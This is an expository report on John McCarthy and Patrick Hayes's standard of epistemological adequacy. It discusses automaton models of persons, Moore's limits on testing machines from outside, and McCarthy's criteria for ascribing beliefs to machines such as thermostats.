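# Epistemological adequacy of formal descriptions of minds

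## What McCarthy required of a description of a mind

A language or formal model is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if it can be used in practice to state the facts that the person or machine actually has. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence (AI), and Patrick Hayes, a British AI researcher, proposed this standard in 1969 in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by reasoning in a formal language, which requires a language that can express the information the program has.

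Minds are a hard case for the standard of epistemological adequacy. Nobody can list what goes on inside another person's head, yet people know a good deal about one another, such as that a clerk knows the train times or that a guest wants to go home. Similarly, the user of a shared computer can seldom read its memory but can often work out what has gone wrong. A formal account that starts from the complete inner state cannot express what these people know, so their knowledge has to be expressed in some other form.

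### Three kinds of adequacy

McCarthy and Hayes called a representation *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. Their examples included a collection of particles with forces acting between each pair, and a system of interacting automata, the model they went on to use for persons. Physicists use such a form when they treat a gas as molecules, each with a position and a velocity, to derive laws about pressure and temperature. Nobody measures the molecules of an actual gas one by one, and the theory does not require it.

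A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine if that person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts it has. The particle description fails this test even for ordinary facts. McCarthy and Hayes gave the examples of "John is at home" and a sentence stating John's telephone number. John is at home in an astronomical number of possible particle arrangements, and someone who knows only that he is at home does not know which one is actual. In principle, a sentence could list all of these arrangements, joined by "or", but no one could write it. The definition includes the words "in practice" to exclude such sentences.

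Ordinary language works well for the facts that people tell one another, but poorly for describing faces. People recognise a familiar face at once but cannot say what they recognise it by, an example McCarthy kept returning to. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, added that people can answer many more questions about a scene when it is in front of them than from memory. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, had the impression that cultures differ in how much they convey about a face in words. If he was right, part of the failure comes from speakers' habits rather than from language itself.

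A representation has the third kind, *heuristic adequacy*, if it can express the reasoning steps that someone actually takes in solving a problem. McCarthy and Hayes offered this definition tentatively and made little use of it.

### Two requirements in one standard

The 1969 definition of epistemological adequacy requires a language to be able to express what someone knows, even when that knowledge is fragmentary. This report calls that the *expressive requirement*. McCarthy and Hayes also used the standard to reject formalisms that need too much information. For instance, they objected to numerical probabilities because people ordinarily lack the information to assign the numbers. That objection assumes that a description should need no information the describer cannot get, which this report calls the *availability requirement*. McCarthy and Hayes used one term for both requirements and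 did not separate them.

A description can fail to express information a person has without requiring information the person lacks. English, for example, lacks the words to express what someone knows about a face, but using it doesn't require any unavailable information. A form with a field for every molecule has the opposite defect. It is still understandable that one definition came to cover both defects, because the second can cause the first. If a formalism accepts only complete entries, someone who has half of what an entry requires cannot record even that half. Unless the formalism allows blanks, requiring unavailable information therefore prevents people from expressing information they have.

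McCarthy and Hayes's formalism could state partial knowledge of the world. They defined a *situation* as the complete state of the world at an instant, which nobody ever knows in full. A program can still name a situation s and assert single facts about it, as in at(John, home, s), without describing the rest. This is a large part of why the formalism lasted. In 1979 McCarthy conceded two of its limits. The 1969 notation could not properly express what someone might know about parallel events in an unknown order, as when a man knows that the telephone rang and the kettle boiled but not which came first. It also could not describe continuous processes.

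McCarthy also used parallel events to argue that a description must suit the information actually available. By 1977 computer scientists had formal models of parallel processes, such as Petri nets, diagrams that show which steps must finish before others can start. McCarthy pointed out that a robot's knowledge of other events in the world will rarely come in that form. Even someone trying to prove an airline reservation system correct has to rely on information about the outside world that is less specific than a program.

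### The wordings of 1977 and 1979

In the 1977 lecture the standard became a test of performance. McCarthy divided AI into two parts. The epistemological part studies which facts an observer with given opportunities can have, how a computer can hold them, and which conclusions they permit. The heuristic part studies how to search for solutions. He then imagined a robot with a stock of sentences in memory:

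- The general sentences of the theory under test are there from the start.
- Whatever comes in through the robot's inputs becomes a further sentence of the theory.
- After that, new sentences appear only as logical consequences of sentences already there.
- Whenever the sentence "I should emit output X now" appears, the robot emits X.

A theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast it ran, could reach the goal by deductions the theory allows. It is epistemologically adequate but heuristically inadequate if some program could reach the goal this way, but none could do so at a reasonable speed.

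The phrase "however fast" removes the problem of search. McCarthy's preferred language was first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", in which every consequence of a set of sentences has a finite proof. A program of unlimited speed could therefore go through the proofs in order until it reached the one it needed. The remaining question is whether a suitable command follows from the theory and the inputs.

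The 1969 definition applied to a representation, while this one, from 1977, applied to a theory, meaning a language together with general facts stated in it. A robot may have words for everything it sees and still fail to cross a river because nobody has told it what boats are for. It may also succeed with a language that leaves out much of what it knows, as long as its goal does not depend on the missing parts. Passing either test therefore does not guarantee passing the other. McCarthy thought most AI formalisms of the day would fail the 1977 test for general intelligence. He also redefined heuristic adequacy, which had been about expressing the steps of reasoning and was now about speed.

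In the 1979 paper, McCarthy again defined epistemological adequacy by what a representation can express. He wrote that an epistemologically adequate representation can express the information "actually available to a subject under given circumstances". His example was seeing a partly hidden person, whom the onlooker completes from memory of earlier looks and from general knowledge of people. For contrast, he cited Laplace, who thought that the positions and velocities of all the particles in the universe gave a metaphysically adequate representation of it. McCarthy had added the circumstances to the definition, which in 1969 had mentioned only the person or machine.

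The larger change was in how McCarthy used the standard, which in 1969 applied to any subject matter, including telephone numbers. In 1979 he summed up his paper in the claim that mental concepts are "needed" for an epistemologically adequate representation of what people know about machines, especially the intelligent machines of the future. His argument starts with a person who has the complete listing of a program. In principle, this person can predict everything the program does by simulating it together with its environment. In practice, he usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, he may not know the initial conditions of the environment, and the simulation might run a billion times too slowly. The easiest way to express what he does know may be a sentence about what the program believes or wants.

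McCarthy's most practical example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. A user complains that the system will not run his job. Perhaps the system believes that he does not want to run the job, that the job has just run, or that he has used up his quota. McCarthy observed that a person can often test these guesses with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works inside.

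In the same paper, McCarthy wrote that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. He thought it may be required to state "reasonably briefly" what someone knows about a machine's state, though qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones (the same structure under other names) would also serve. The time-sharing case is good evidence that a describer with partial access needs a vocabulary for partial facts. There is less support for the claim that this vocabulary must be mental. A technician who says "the job table lists him as finished" has also described part of the state, without mentioning belief. McCarthy's best reply is probably that the technician has to know there is a job table, while the complaining user does not. That reply depends on which terms the user has available and doesn't show that non-mental terms are unable to express the same facts.

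McCarthy seems to have held both wordings at once, one for judging theories that a robot will act on and the other for judging ways of recording information, so the development was less tidy than the dates suggest. The 1977 lecture already lists the 1979 paper on mental qualities as forthcoming, and that paper contains a version of the 1977 test, in which McCarthy would count the epistemological problem as solved once solutions "logically followed from the data".

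### Adequate for whom, and when

Whether a description is adequate depends on the describer and the occasion as well as on the description itself. McCarthy noted that a program that can represent fluids only by the positions and velocities of molecules could not handle the information it has about a cup of hot coffee. A specialist in fluid dynamics would use a coarser description, the distribution of density, velocity, temperature and pressure through the liquid. McCarthy judged that useless too for expressing what a television camera can pick up. But in a laboratory with probes all through the cup, those distributions might be exactly what the experimenter has, even though the coffee is the same.

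McCarthy distinguished two kinds of inquiry into minds. Scientists can study the structure of humans or machines for years and experiment on many individuals, while someone in a particular situation, with particular opportunities to observe, can learn much less. He held that AI has to care about the second kind as much as the first. He could imagine deducing the rules of everyday knowledge from physics and the structure of the knower, but he could not see how anyone could express what the senses actually deliver without using mental concepts. In 1977 he had similarly complained that philosophers emphasised what is knowable with the best possible opportunities to observe and compute.

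In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) later called the describer's position the *informatic situation*, meaning the kinds of information and the reasoning methods available to a person, animal or program. In everyday life this often means knowing more about a whole than about its parts. People can see and feel the seams of a baseball and how far it gives when squeezed, which is more useful to them than whatever they have read about its insides. McCarthy dismissed the "Laplacean fantasy" of beings who predict the future from every particle. He suggested that more plausible super-beings would be better at using the information that reaches their senses, and might have more senses, such as ultrasound.

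The mention of reasoning methods raises the question of how long the reasoning may take, which none of these wordings settles. The coffee passage of 1979 counts whatever the program can deduce as available, without specifying a time limit. If there is no limit, a person who knows the axioms of arithmetic already has every theorem that follows from them, but if there is one, what he has depends on how fast he thinks.

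### Knowledge as a set of possibilities

A *proposition* is what a sentence states, and it is true or false. A *predicate* is an expression with gaps, such as "x is at home" or "x knows that p", that becomes true or false once the gaps are filled. A *state* is the condition of a system at one moment, in enough detail to determine what the system does next when combined with later inputs.

The most influential formal account of knowledge is the *possible-worlds analysis* that the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On this analysis, an agent knows p when p is true in every situation compatible with what the agent knows. Logicians write R(w,v) to mean that, for all the agent knows in world w, the actual world might be v. The agent knows p in w exactly when p is true in every v such that R(w,v).

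A two-world example shows how this works. Mary stands in the street and sees a light in John's kitchen. In world 1, John is at home. In world 2, he has gone out and left the light on. Mary cannot rule out either world. She knows that the light is on, because that is true in both worlds, but she does not know that John is at home, because that is false in world 2. John can tell the worlds apart, because in each world only that world is compatible with what he knows. He therefore knows in both worlds whether he is at home. Since this is true in both worlds, Mary knows that John knows whether he is at home, although she does not know whether he is.

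This is a precise statement of partial knowledge about someone else's knowledge, without an inventory of John's brain. The analysis therefore does well on the expressive requirement, at least for facts of this kind. Its drawback is logical omniscience, the implication that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Someone also has to supply the set of compatible worlds, which was easy for Mary and John only because the example stipulated it.

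The same three questions apply to each of the ten descriptions of minds that follow, from a network of automata to a language model. What can the describer find out with the access he has? What does the description need before anyone can use it? What remains undetermined about the agent's beliefs after the describer has used all his evidence? The easier part of the last question is whether several assignments of belief fit all the evidence, a situation philosophers call *underdetermination*. The harder part is whether some further fact makes one of those assignments the right one. *Indeterminacy* is the claim that no such fact exists.

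## A person described as an automaton

An *automaton* is a device that moves from one state to another in steps. Its present state and the signals that reach it determine its next state, and its present state alone determines the signals it sends out. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile, and a push locks it again. In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes treated the world as a network of such devices. Each person in a room might be one automaton and the rest of the room one or more others, connected by lines that carry signals. Anyone who knew every automaton's starting state and every signal that would arrive from outside the network could calculate everything the network would do.

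McCarthy and Hayes admitted that nobody knows enough about a person to describe them fully as an automaton. They used the model anyway because it let them define what it means that someone *can* do something. A program that chooses among actions needs that notion, and a complete prediction does not supply it because the prediction includes only the one thing each person will do.

### What an automaton can bring about

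Under the 1969 definition, what an automaton p can do is determined by cutting the lines that carry p's signals to the rest of the network and feeding in signals by hand. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of hand-fed signals would eventually put the network into a state that meets the condition. The rules inside p, which determine which signals p will actually send, don't affect what p can do.

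McCarthy and Hayes gave an example with three boxes, each with a number as its state:

- Box 1 adds to its number whatever box 2 sends, which is always 1. It sends 2 while its own number is 0, and 1 otherwise.
- Box 2 adds to its number the signal from box 1 plus twice the signal from box 3.
- Box 3 stays at 0 if it is at 0 and otherwise counts up by one. It sends 0 while its number is 0, and 1 otherwise.

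All three boxes start at 0. In the first step box 1 sends 2 and box 3 sends 0, so box 2 goes to 2. In the same step box 1 moves to 1, and it sends 1 from then on, so box 2 goes to 3, then 4, and so on. Box 2 is therefore never in state 1. If we cut the line from box 1 and feed in a 1 at the first step, box 2 goes to 1, so box 1 can put box 2 in state 1, although it never will. If we restore that line and cut the one from box 3 instead, the signal we feed in counts double, so it adds 0 or 2 to the 2 that arrives from box 1. Box 2 goes to 2 or 4 and only increases afterwards, so box 3 cannot put it in state 1.

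The example needs numbers that never wrap around. If the boxes counted in a circle, like the hours on a clock, box 2 would eventually reach state 1 without any interference. But the model requires finite automata, and boxes whose numbers rise forever are not finite. Stopping the counters at some highest number would fix this without changing any of the three results.

If signals also arrive from outside the network, the definition has two versions. The strict version requires a single sequence of outputs that achieves the goal whatever signals arrive. The generous version lets the outputs depend on the signals p receives. Someone who must press the button under whichever lamp lights up can do so only in the generous sense. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which version was preferable. In both, what p can do depends on its place in the network, not on its internal structure.

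That is an odd account of people, so they moved the cut. If it is at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over. If it is where nerve impulses enter the muscles, he cannot, because his muscles are too weak. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he never learned, because suitable nerve signals exist. To make it true that he cannot dial a secret number he does not know, they had to imagine an organ of will that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, and cut there. Even that cut gives the wrong result for someone who says he cannot leave without saying goodbye because it would hurt a child's feelings. They concluded that there is no single best notion of "can" and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence. As the cut is moved to bring the definition nearer to ordinary speech, the describer needs to know more about the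 inside of the person.

The same method covers causes and "if" sentences. An automaton caused a condition if a change in its output would have prevented that condition. To test "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", one cuts yesterday's network where the nerves leave the speaker's head, feeds in the signals for striking, and sees whether the match lights, which it would not if it were wet. McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to use "if" sentences like this one to learn from their mistakes.

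### Four objections to the model

McCarthy and Hayes listed four difficulties with using the model for particular situations. An automaton that represents someone's knowledge has a huge number of states. They suggested 2^(10^10), the number of states of a memory with ten billion binary digits. Geometric facts, such as the shape of a lump of clay, are hard to represent. The lines are fixed, so a person who may pick up any object in the room would need a line to every one. Most seriously, they said, the model is epistemologically inadequate, because nobody knows a person well enough to list his internal states.

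Size is the easiest of these problems to deal with. McCarthy observed in *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* (1975) that an automaton is usually presented as a table with an entry for each combination of state and input, which suits textbook examples with fewer than 20 entries. But even the smallest calculators have more than a million states, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. He proposed writing states as numbers or lists and giving the rule for the next state as a formula or a program. People who only prove general theorems about automata don't need even this, because they never have to write down a particular automaton.

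McCarthy also allowed automata whose rule gives only a set of possible next states. His example was the customer of an airline reservation system, who may try to book or cancel a seat at any time. The description does not have to specify which he will do. This answers a small part of the fourth objection, because the describer can now record that he doesn't know the customer's next move. But he still needs a list of the customer's possible states. A friend who knows only that the customer hates night flights cannot record that fact until someone works out in which states a person hates night flights.

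### What tests from outside can reveal

A describer who cannot look inside an automaton can still test it. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore had already studied how much such tests reveal. The experimenter feeds inputs to a machine and watches its outputs without opening it, and may choose each input based on the outputs so far. A *simple experiment* uses one copy of the machine, while a *multiple experiment* uses several copies that all start in the same state.

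Moore's first theorem is that there exists a machine with the following two properties: some experiment can tell any two of its states apart, but no simple experiment can determine which state it was in at the start. He proved this with a machine of four states that accepts the inputs 0 and 1:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q1 | 0 | q4 | q3 |
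| q2 | 0 | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | 0 | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | 1 | q2 | q2 |

Suppose the experimenter has this table and sees the output 0, so the machine is in q1, q2 or q3. If his first input is 0, both q1 and q3 lead to q4, and no later input can show which of the two the machine started in. If his first input is 1, q1 and q2 both lead to q3, and he can no longer tell those two apart. With a second copy of the machine in the same state, he could try one input on each. Svozil, in *Finite automata models of quantized systems*, connects this with complementarity in quantum physics, where measuring one property can rule out measuring another.

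The theorem shows that some machines are like this, not that all are, so it does not by itself show that people are. People do resemble Moore's machine in that nobody has a second copy of a person and questions change what people think. Asking a guest what the missing painting used to show draws his attention to the empty wall, and the host can no longer watch whether he notices it unprompted. But people also remember their earlier states and can report them, while Moore's machine keeps no record of whether it came from q1 or q3. Even with Moore's machine, the experimenter loses only information about the past, because a single input always reveals the present state. If input 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, for instance, the machine must now be in q4. The theorem is therefore a greater obstacle to finding out what someone believed before a question than what he believes after it.

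Moore's second theorem concerns an experimenter who does not have the table. For any machine and any multiple experiment on it, other machines would have produced the same outcome, although some further experiment could distinguish them from the original. This is because every experiment ends after finitely many steps, and a machine may have states that it reaches only later. A lamp that lights on each of its first thousand presses may contain a counter that keeps it dark on press 1,001. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) concludes that finite observation can put a lower bound on the number of a system's states but never an upper bound.

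This limit disappears if the experimenter knows the possible inputs and knows in advance that the machine has at most n states. If two such machines ever behave differently from their starting states, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. He can therefore try every sequence of that length, each on a fresh copy, and identify the machine, except for differences that no experiment from that starting state could reveal. With two inputs and ten states, he needs 524,288 copies. Moore also proved a version that needs only one copy, for machines that can get from any state to any other.

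A human body is finite, so some bound presumably exists for people too, but with anything like 2^(10^10) states it is of no practical use. Several machines will always fit the evidence available to an outside observer, and if beliefs depend on internal states, those machines may have different beliefs. An engineer who opens the casing can do better, because he can count the memory cells and get Moore's bound from the count.

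### Two Martians and the parts of the world

Even someone who knew every state would have to decide what the parts are, and who can do what depends on that decision. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a collection of people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. Under the second division, the automaton made of heads can make everybody stand up at once, which no single part can do under the first.

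The first Martian can argue that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. His argument is especially convincing when the meeting ends, because the heads then stop interacting with one another but keep interacting with their bodies.

McCarthy and Hayes tried to turn this into a formal argument. They considered an automaton with k states and no inputs, and wrote its states into the cells of a grid with m rows and n columns, where mn is at least k. Each way of filling the grid describes the automaton as two interacting parts, with the row as the state of one part and the column as the state of the other. At first each part sends the other its exact state, so there are as many signals as states. Signals that always have the same effect on the receiver can then count as one. A division into parts is good if few signals remain.

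They said that the count was not worth working out in detail but would show that only a few automata have a good division. From this they inferred that an automaton with one good division will very rarely have a second that differs by more than a renaming of states. They concluded that it is "overwhelmingly probable" that the customary division of the world into people and things has a unique and objective status.

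The claim that good divisions are rare is correct, and a count for one size illustrates this. There are more than 10^4,300 automata with 10,000 states, even if those that differ only in the names of their states count as one. There are fewer than 10^861 pairs of 100-state parts with two signals in each direction. So fewer than one in 10^3,400 of the 10,000-state automata can be divided into such a pair.

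The step to uniqueness is much weaker. The count shows how rarely an automaton picked at random has a good division, but uniqueness depends on how often an automaton with one good division has another. These frequencies can be very different, because whatever makes one good division possible may produce others. For example, a system of three loosely connected parts has three good divisions into two, each separating one part from the other two. McCarthy and Hayes could reply that all three divisions follow the same boundaries, and that their claim was about the finest good division. That claim seems reasonable, but their count does not address it.

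Mathematicians have since studied the extreme case, in which the parts exchange no signals. Naquin and Gadouleau (2022), in *Factorisation in the semiring of finite dynamical systems*, report that the proportion of systems that split into two such parts shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows, which agrees with the 1969 claim about rarity. But some systems split in more than one way. For example, two lamps that both switch between on and off at every step have four joint states, which form two separate loops of two states each. A single switching lamp paired with a two-state part that never changes has the same pattern. The unchanging part corresponds to whether the two lamps match, which is fixed at the start. The same system therefore divides into either two changing parts or a changing part and a frozen one, and no renaming of states turns one division into the other.

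*Roots in the semiring of finite deterministic dynamical systems* (2024) likewise notes that such systems have several factorisations "in general". Mathematicians use this phrase to mean that uniqueness cannot be assumed, not that it usually fails. Naquin and Gadouleau proved that if one part is known and has a state in which it can stay for ever, the other part is unique. The switching lamp has no such state, which is why it allows two answers.

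The probability argument is also weak because it treats the world as a random draw from all possible automata, and nothing suggests that it is one. I would put more weight on the first Martian's own argument, which compares two proposed divisions by how much their parts interact. It shows that dividing the system into people is better than dividing it into all the heads and all the bodies, but it doesn't rule out another division that is at least as good.

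### Definitions inside an approximate theory

McCarthy returned to the problem in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* and no longer relied on a unique division of the world. He wrote that the 1969 paper had overlooked the fact that a sentence with "can" does not necessarily translate into a single assertion about the world. The method of cutting lines changes one component of the network and leaves the others alone. That makes sense in a model with separate components, but McCarthy thought the world itself usually has no such structure.

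McCarthy illustrated this with a quantity u that depends on x, y and z. When all three are 1, u is 3. When x is 2 and the others are 1, u is 5. Within this theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because the "if" means changing only x. Someone may object that in the real world y would have changed along with x. McCarthy proposed defining the sentence's meaning within the theory, which he called *definition relative to an approximate theory*.

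An approximate theory applies only in some states of the world. When it does, the detailed state has a counterpart in the approximate theory, and certain quantities have the same value in both. The approximate theory may also contain quantities that match nothing in the detailed one. Someone might define a match for them, but McCarthy expected the definition to look arbitrary.

McCarthy's everyday example has two ski instructors. One says that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees in the turn. The other says he fell because he didn't put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. McCarthy held that they can agree because they share a theory of skiing, within which the answer may be quite rigorous. The film shows only what the pupil did with his knees and his weight, but the instructors can use the theory to work out what would have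 happened otherwise, without imagining how the whole world would have been different.

McCarthy treated *deliberate action* in the same way. A machine's output is a deliberate action if different intentions would have changed it. An action is free, relative to a theory that ascribes beliefs, if changing the belief "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have stopped it. Both definitions need a theory in which one intention or belief can change while the rest stay fixed, but they don't require a description of the resulting state of the whole world. McCarthy added that a concept like deliberate action may seem to vanish when someone looks for it in detailed states of the world.

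This improves on the availability requirement because the ski instructors' theory uses the skier's knees and weight, which they can see, rather than the state of every muscle. It is less clear that this settles the Martians' dispute. Each Martian could state his own theory and accept that the other's answers about "can" are correct within the other's theory, but they would still disagree about which theory to use. McCarthy separated these *external* questions, about whether to accept a theory, from *internal* ones that have definite answers inside it. He said that a theory must be "sufficiently preferred" before its answers count as answers about the world. He gave no test for this, though the instructors did not need one because they already agreed on which theory to use.

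### Robots that know their own physics

McCarthy's Life robots, from the same paper, are meant to show that describers need to refer to beliefs and purposes even when they have plenty of facts. Life is a grid of cells invented by the British mathematician John Conway. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three neighbours are on. All other cells are off at the next step. Although these rules are simple, some patterns of cells work as general-purpose computers that build copies of themselves. McCarthy imagined a population of these patterns, programmed to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals with or against one another.

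These robots can know the complete physics of their world and, if it began with finitely many cells switched on, can also have a record of its starting state. They can therefore work out one another's states without running any tests, so Moore's limits do not constrain them. A robot can simulate as much of its world's history as it has room to store, but the simulation runs slower than the world does, so it never catches up with the present. McCarthy argued that no shortcut could work for every configuration, because someone could then build a robot that predicted its own future and did something other than what it predicted. Instead of a detailed proof, he gave an analogy with the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

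McCarthy then claimed, "without any idea of how to give a mathematical proof", that a successful robot would need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to other robots. It would predict that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. The robot might have this theory from the start, learn it from experience, or find out how robots are built from cells through a kind of experimental biology. It might also derive the theory from the physics and the starting state together, but not from the physics alone, because Life permits infinitely many kinds of robot. McCarthy thought people are in a similar position, since neurons could support any mental structure. Finding out which one humans have requires psychological experiments or examining the brain.

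The grid description meets the availability requirement only if there is no time limit on the deductions that count as available information. Without a limit, the Life robots have every fact about their rivals' past and present.

As with the time-sharing system, the case for beliefs in particular is weaker. The impossibility result shows that no fast method works for every configuration, but fast methods can still work for some, and McCarthy mentioned static patterns and single moving ones as easy cases. A robot does need some shortcut for predicting its rivals, but it might track larger structures made of cells, without any term for what a rival believes or wants. McCarthy took the example to suggest that much of human mental structure is necessary for solving problems and not an accident of evolution or physics, but this depends on the claim he could not prove.

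## A thermostat described as having beliefs

McCarthy and Hayes made a first attempt in 1969 to define what makes a statement such as "the time-sharing system believes my quota has run out" true or false. They used a *belief predicate* B(s,p), which is true when a machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p. A belief predicate is like a table that lists the machine's beliefs for each of its states. Anyone can draw up such a table, so McCarthy and Hayes suggested six questions to ask about the machine under a given belief predicate. They asked whether its beliefs are consistent, whether it reasons by deriving new beliefs from old ones, whether it observes its surroundings, whether it acts rationally on its beliefs, whether it communicates, and whether it is self-conscious, with beliefs about itself.

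They warned that a statement about a single belief means nothing on its own, because someone can always build a predicate that makes it true. For example, if B(on, "Napoleon lost at Waterloo") is defined as true for a desk lamp, then the lamp believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo whenever it is lit. Its beliefs are consistent, since it has only one, but the answers to the other five questions are all no. The lamp did not learn about Waterloo from its surroundings, draws no conclusions from it and does nothing because of it.

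### Definitions by behaviour and by structure

Ten years later McCarthy turned such questions into a general method of definition. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he distinguished *behavioural* definitions, which define a mental quality by what a system does or would do, from *structural* definitions, which refer to the system's state. He found behavioural definitions cautious but awkward, because one mental quality can keep another from showing. For example, someone may think a colleague thick-headed but be too polite to say so. McCarthy admitted that a behaviourist can get around particular cases like this one, but he thought that a behaviourist who tried to understand a computer by defining its qualities one at a time would make no progress. The behaviourist would have to guess at a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control unit and input and output all at once, and test the predictions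 of the whole guess.

McCarthy's main argument against defining mental qualities by behaviour came from programming. Programmers build certain mental qualities into a program to get a certain behaviour, but other qualities could have produced the same behaviour, and the program doesn't always behave as they intended.

An engineer who knows how a machine works can write a *first-order structural definition* for it, which is one particular B(s,p). For a reservation system, the definition might be that the system believes seat 12A is taken when a certain memory cell holds a 1. This definition applies only to that system. A general definition would need a single rule, B(W,M,s,p), that covers every machine M in every world W. McCarthy thought such a rule was impossible but offered no proof.

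McCarthy instead proposed a *second-order definition*, one that generalises about predicates as well as about individual things. His definition, β(W,M,B), is a set of criteria for judging whether a whole predicate B is a good account of what M believes in W. B is good if it gives the machine the beliefs people would expect it to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. A machine in state s then believes a single proposition p if every reasonably good predicate makes B(s,p) true. McCarthy noted that the criteria can't guarantee that a suitable predicate exists or that there is only one. The same problem arises with the speaker of an unknown language.

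McCarthy used the distinction to answer the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1973 Davidson had argued that nobody could define the mental states of an artificial man in physical terms, even with full knowledge of his construction. McCarthy took this argument to rule out first-order definitions but not second-order ones. He conjectured that many arguments against reducing the mind to physics would likewise rule out only first-order definitions, and he hoped for a theorem of logic showing that some second-order definitions cannot be reduced to first-order ones.

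These definitions are hard to reconcile with the availability requirement, because they refer to the machine's states, which the user of a time-sharing system can't see. McCarthy could reply that a definition only has to establish what makes an ascription good, and that people can judge from partial evidence whether an ascription meets the definition. That seems right, but the user is then guessing about states he cannot list.

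### Seven criteria for a belief predicate

McCarthy's criteria for belief were these:

- The set of beliefs contains sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members.
- The beliefs change in a reasonable way. New ones follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive as messages or observations, and the set does not change too quickly.
- The beliefs are as consistent as possible, although a describer may sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent ones.
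- Some beliefs express goals ("It would be good if ..."), and the machine does what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour this explains, the better the predicate.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- Where it makes sense, the machine has beliefs about its own mental state, for instance that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
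- The predicate is economical. It uses no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state, and it preferably fits a whole family of machines.

Economy is the only one of these criteria that does not correspond to any of the six questions from 1969. McCarthy included it so that a stone, which does nothing, would have no beliefs. The person describing a machine states its beliefs in whatever language is convenient, and the machine need not store any sentences. People can therefore talk about the beliefs of dogs and corporations without supposing that either thinks in English.

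McCarthy conceded that the criteria were vague but thought they should stay somewhat vague, because people want to ascribe belief in a range of related cases.

### Three beliefs and one goal

Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heat on when the room falls to 19, turns it off when the room reaches 21, and changes nothing in between. McCarthy's simplest belief predicate gives it three possible beliefs, which it holds one at a time: the room is too cold, too hot or OK. Its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on or what it believes.

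The thermostat's beliefs are consistent because it never holds two of them at once. McCarthy instead attributed their consistency to their being independent of one another, which they are not, since a room cannot be both too hot and too cold. The beliefs come from observation and change only when the temperature crosses a threshold. McCarthy acknowledged that the thermostat does no reasoning. "The room is too cold" implies that the room is not too hot, but the predicate has no sentence for this, so the thermostat meets the first criterion only because the describer chose such a small language. The criterion about assertions does not apply because the thermostat sends the furnace only commands, and nothing in its behaviour requires ascribing it beliefs about itself.

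The rationality criterion gives a less simple result. When the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it calls for heat, as its goal requires. At 20 degrees, however, the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down. If the machine is only the box on the wall, it behaves the same way in both cases, because the box sends no message in either. If the machine includes the furnace, the same belief and goal go with two different behaviours. How well the ascription explains the machine therefore depends on where the describer draws the machine's boundary, as it did for the two Martians.

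McCarthy wrote that if one predicate ascribes only part of what another does and explains just as much, the smaller one is better. By that rule, it seems the thermostat should have two beliefs rather than the three he gave it. If we remove "The room is OK", the thermostat has one belief when the room is cold, another when it is hot, and none in between. These two beliefs distinguish the same three states and explain the same messages.

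He also considered a rival predicate, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He said it was not clear which predicate was better, but he would use the rival to allow for errors in the thermometer. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and the thermostat is calling for heat. Its thermometer may be reading three degrees low with the dial set to 20, or someone may have turned the dial up to 23. The simple predicate gives "The room is too cold" in both cases. The rival gives "It is 17 and should be 20" in the first and "It is 20 and should be 23" in the second, so a repairman could tell a faulty thermometer from a changed setting.

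If both predicates are reasonably good, the thermostat believes only what they have in common. Taken literally, they share no sentence, so it would believe nothing. The first criterion supports adding "The room is too cold" to the rival, because it is an obvious consequence of "It is 17 and should be 20", and the two would then agree. But economy is a reason not to add it, and McCarthy did not specify how to weigh the criteria against each other.

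McCarthy chose the thermostat because its simplicity shows what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly to provoke people who regarded talk of machine beliefs as sloppy thinking. He did not claim that anyone needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he saw a modest benefit in ascribing them, since the same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. He also denied that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to the describer's language.

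### When something goes wrong

Describing a machine as having beliefs is more useful when the machine makes a mistake. In a May 1983 draft for *Psychology Today*, McCarthy quoted an example from the instructions for an electric blanket (McCarthy (1983), *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*). According to the instructions, a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. Most people don't need the word "think" to understand this, McCarthy wrote, but the manufacturer was probably right that it would help some people.

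The control is wrong if it believes that the room is hot, but right if it believes that the air around it is hot. Both predicates match the same states and outputs and use the same number of sentences. In *Reading McDermott*, a review of a book on the mind by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, Akman (2003) asks how a thermostat's belief gets its content. The seven criteria do not settle this. The manufacturer's version is natural because the buyer cares about the room, which is a fact about the buyer and not about the control.

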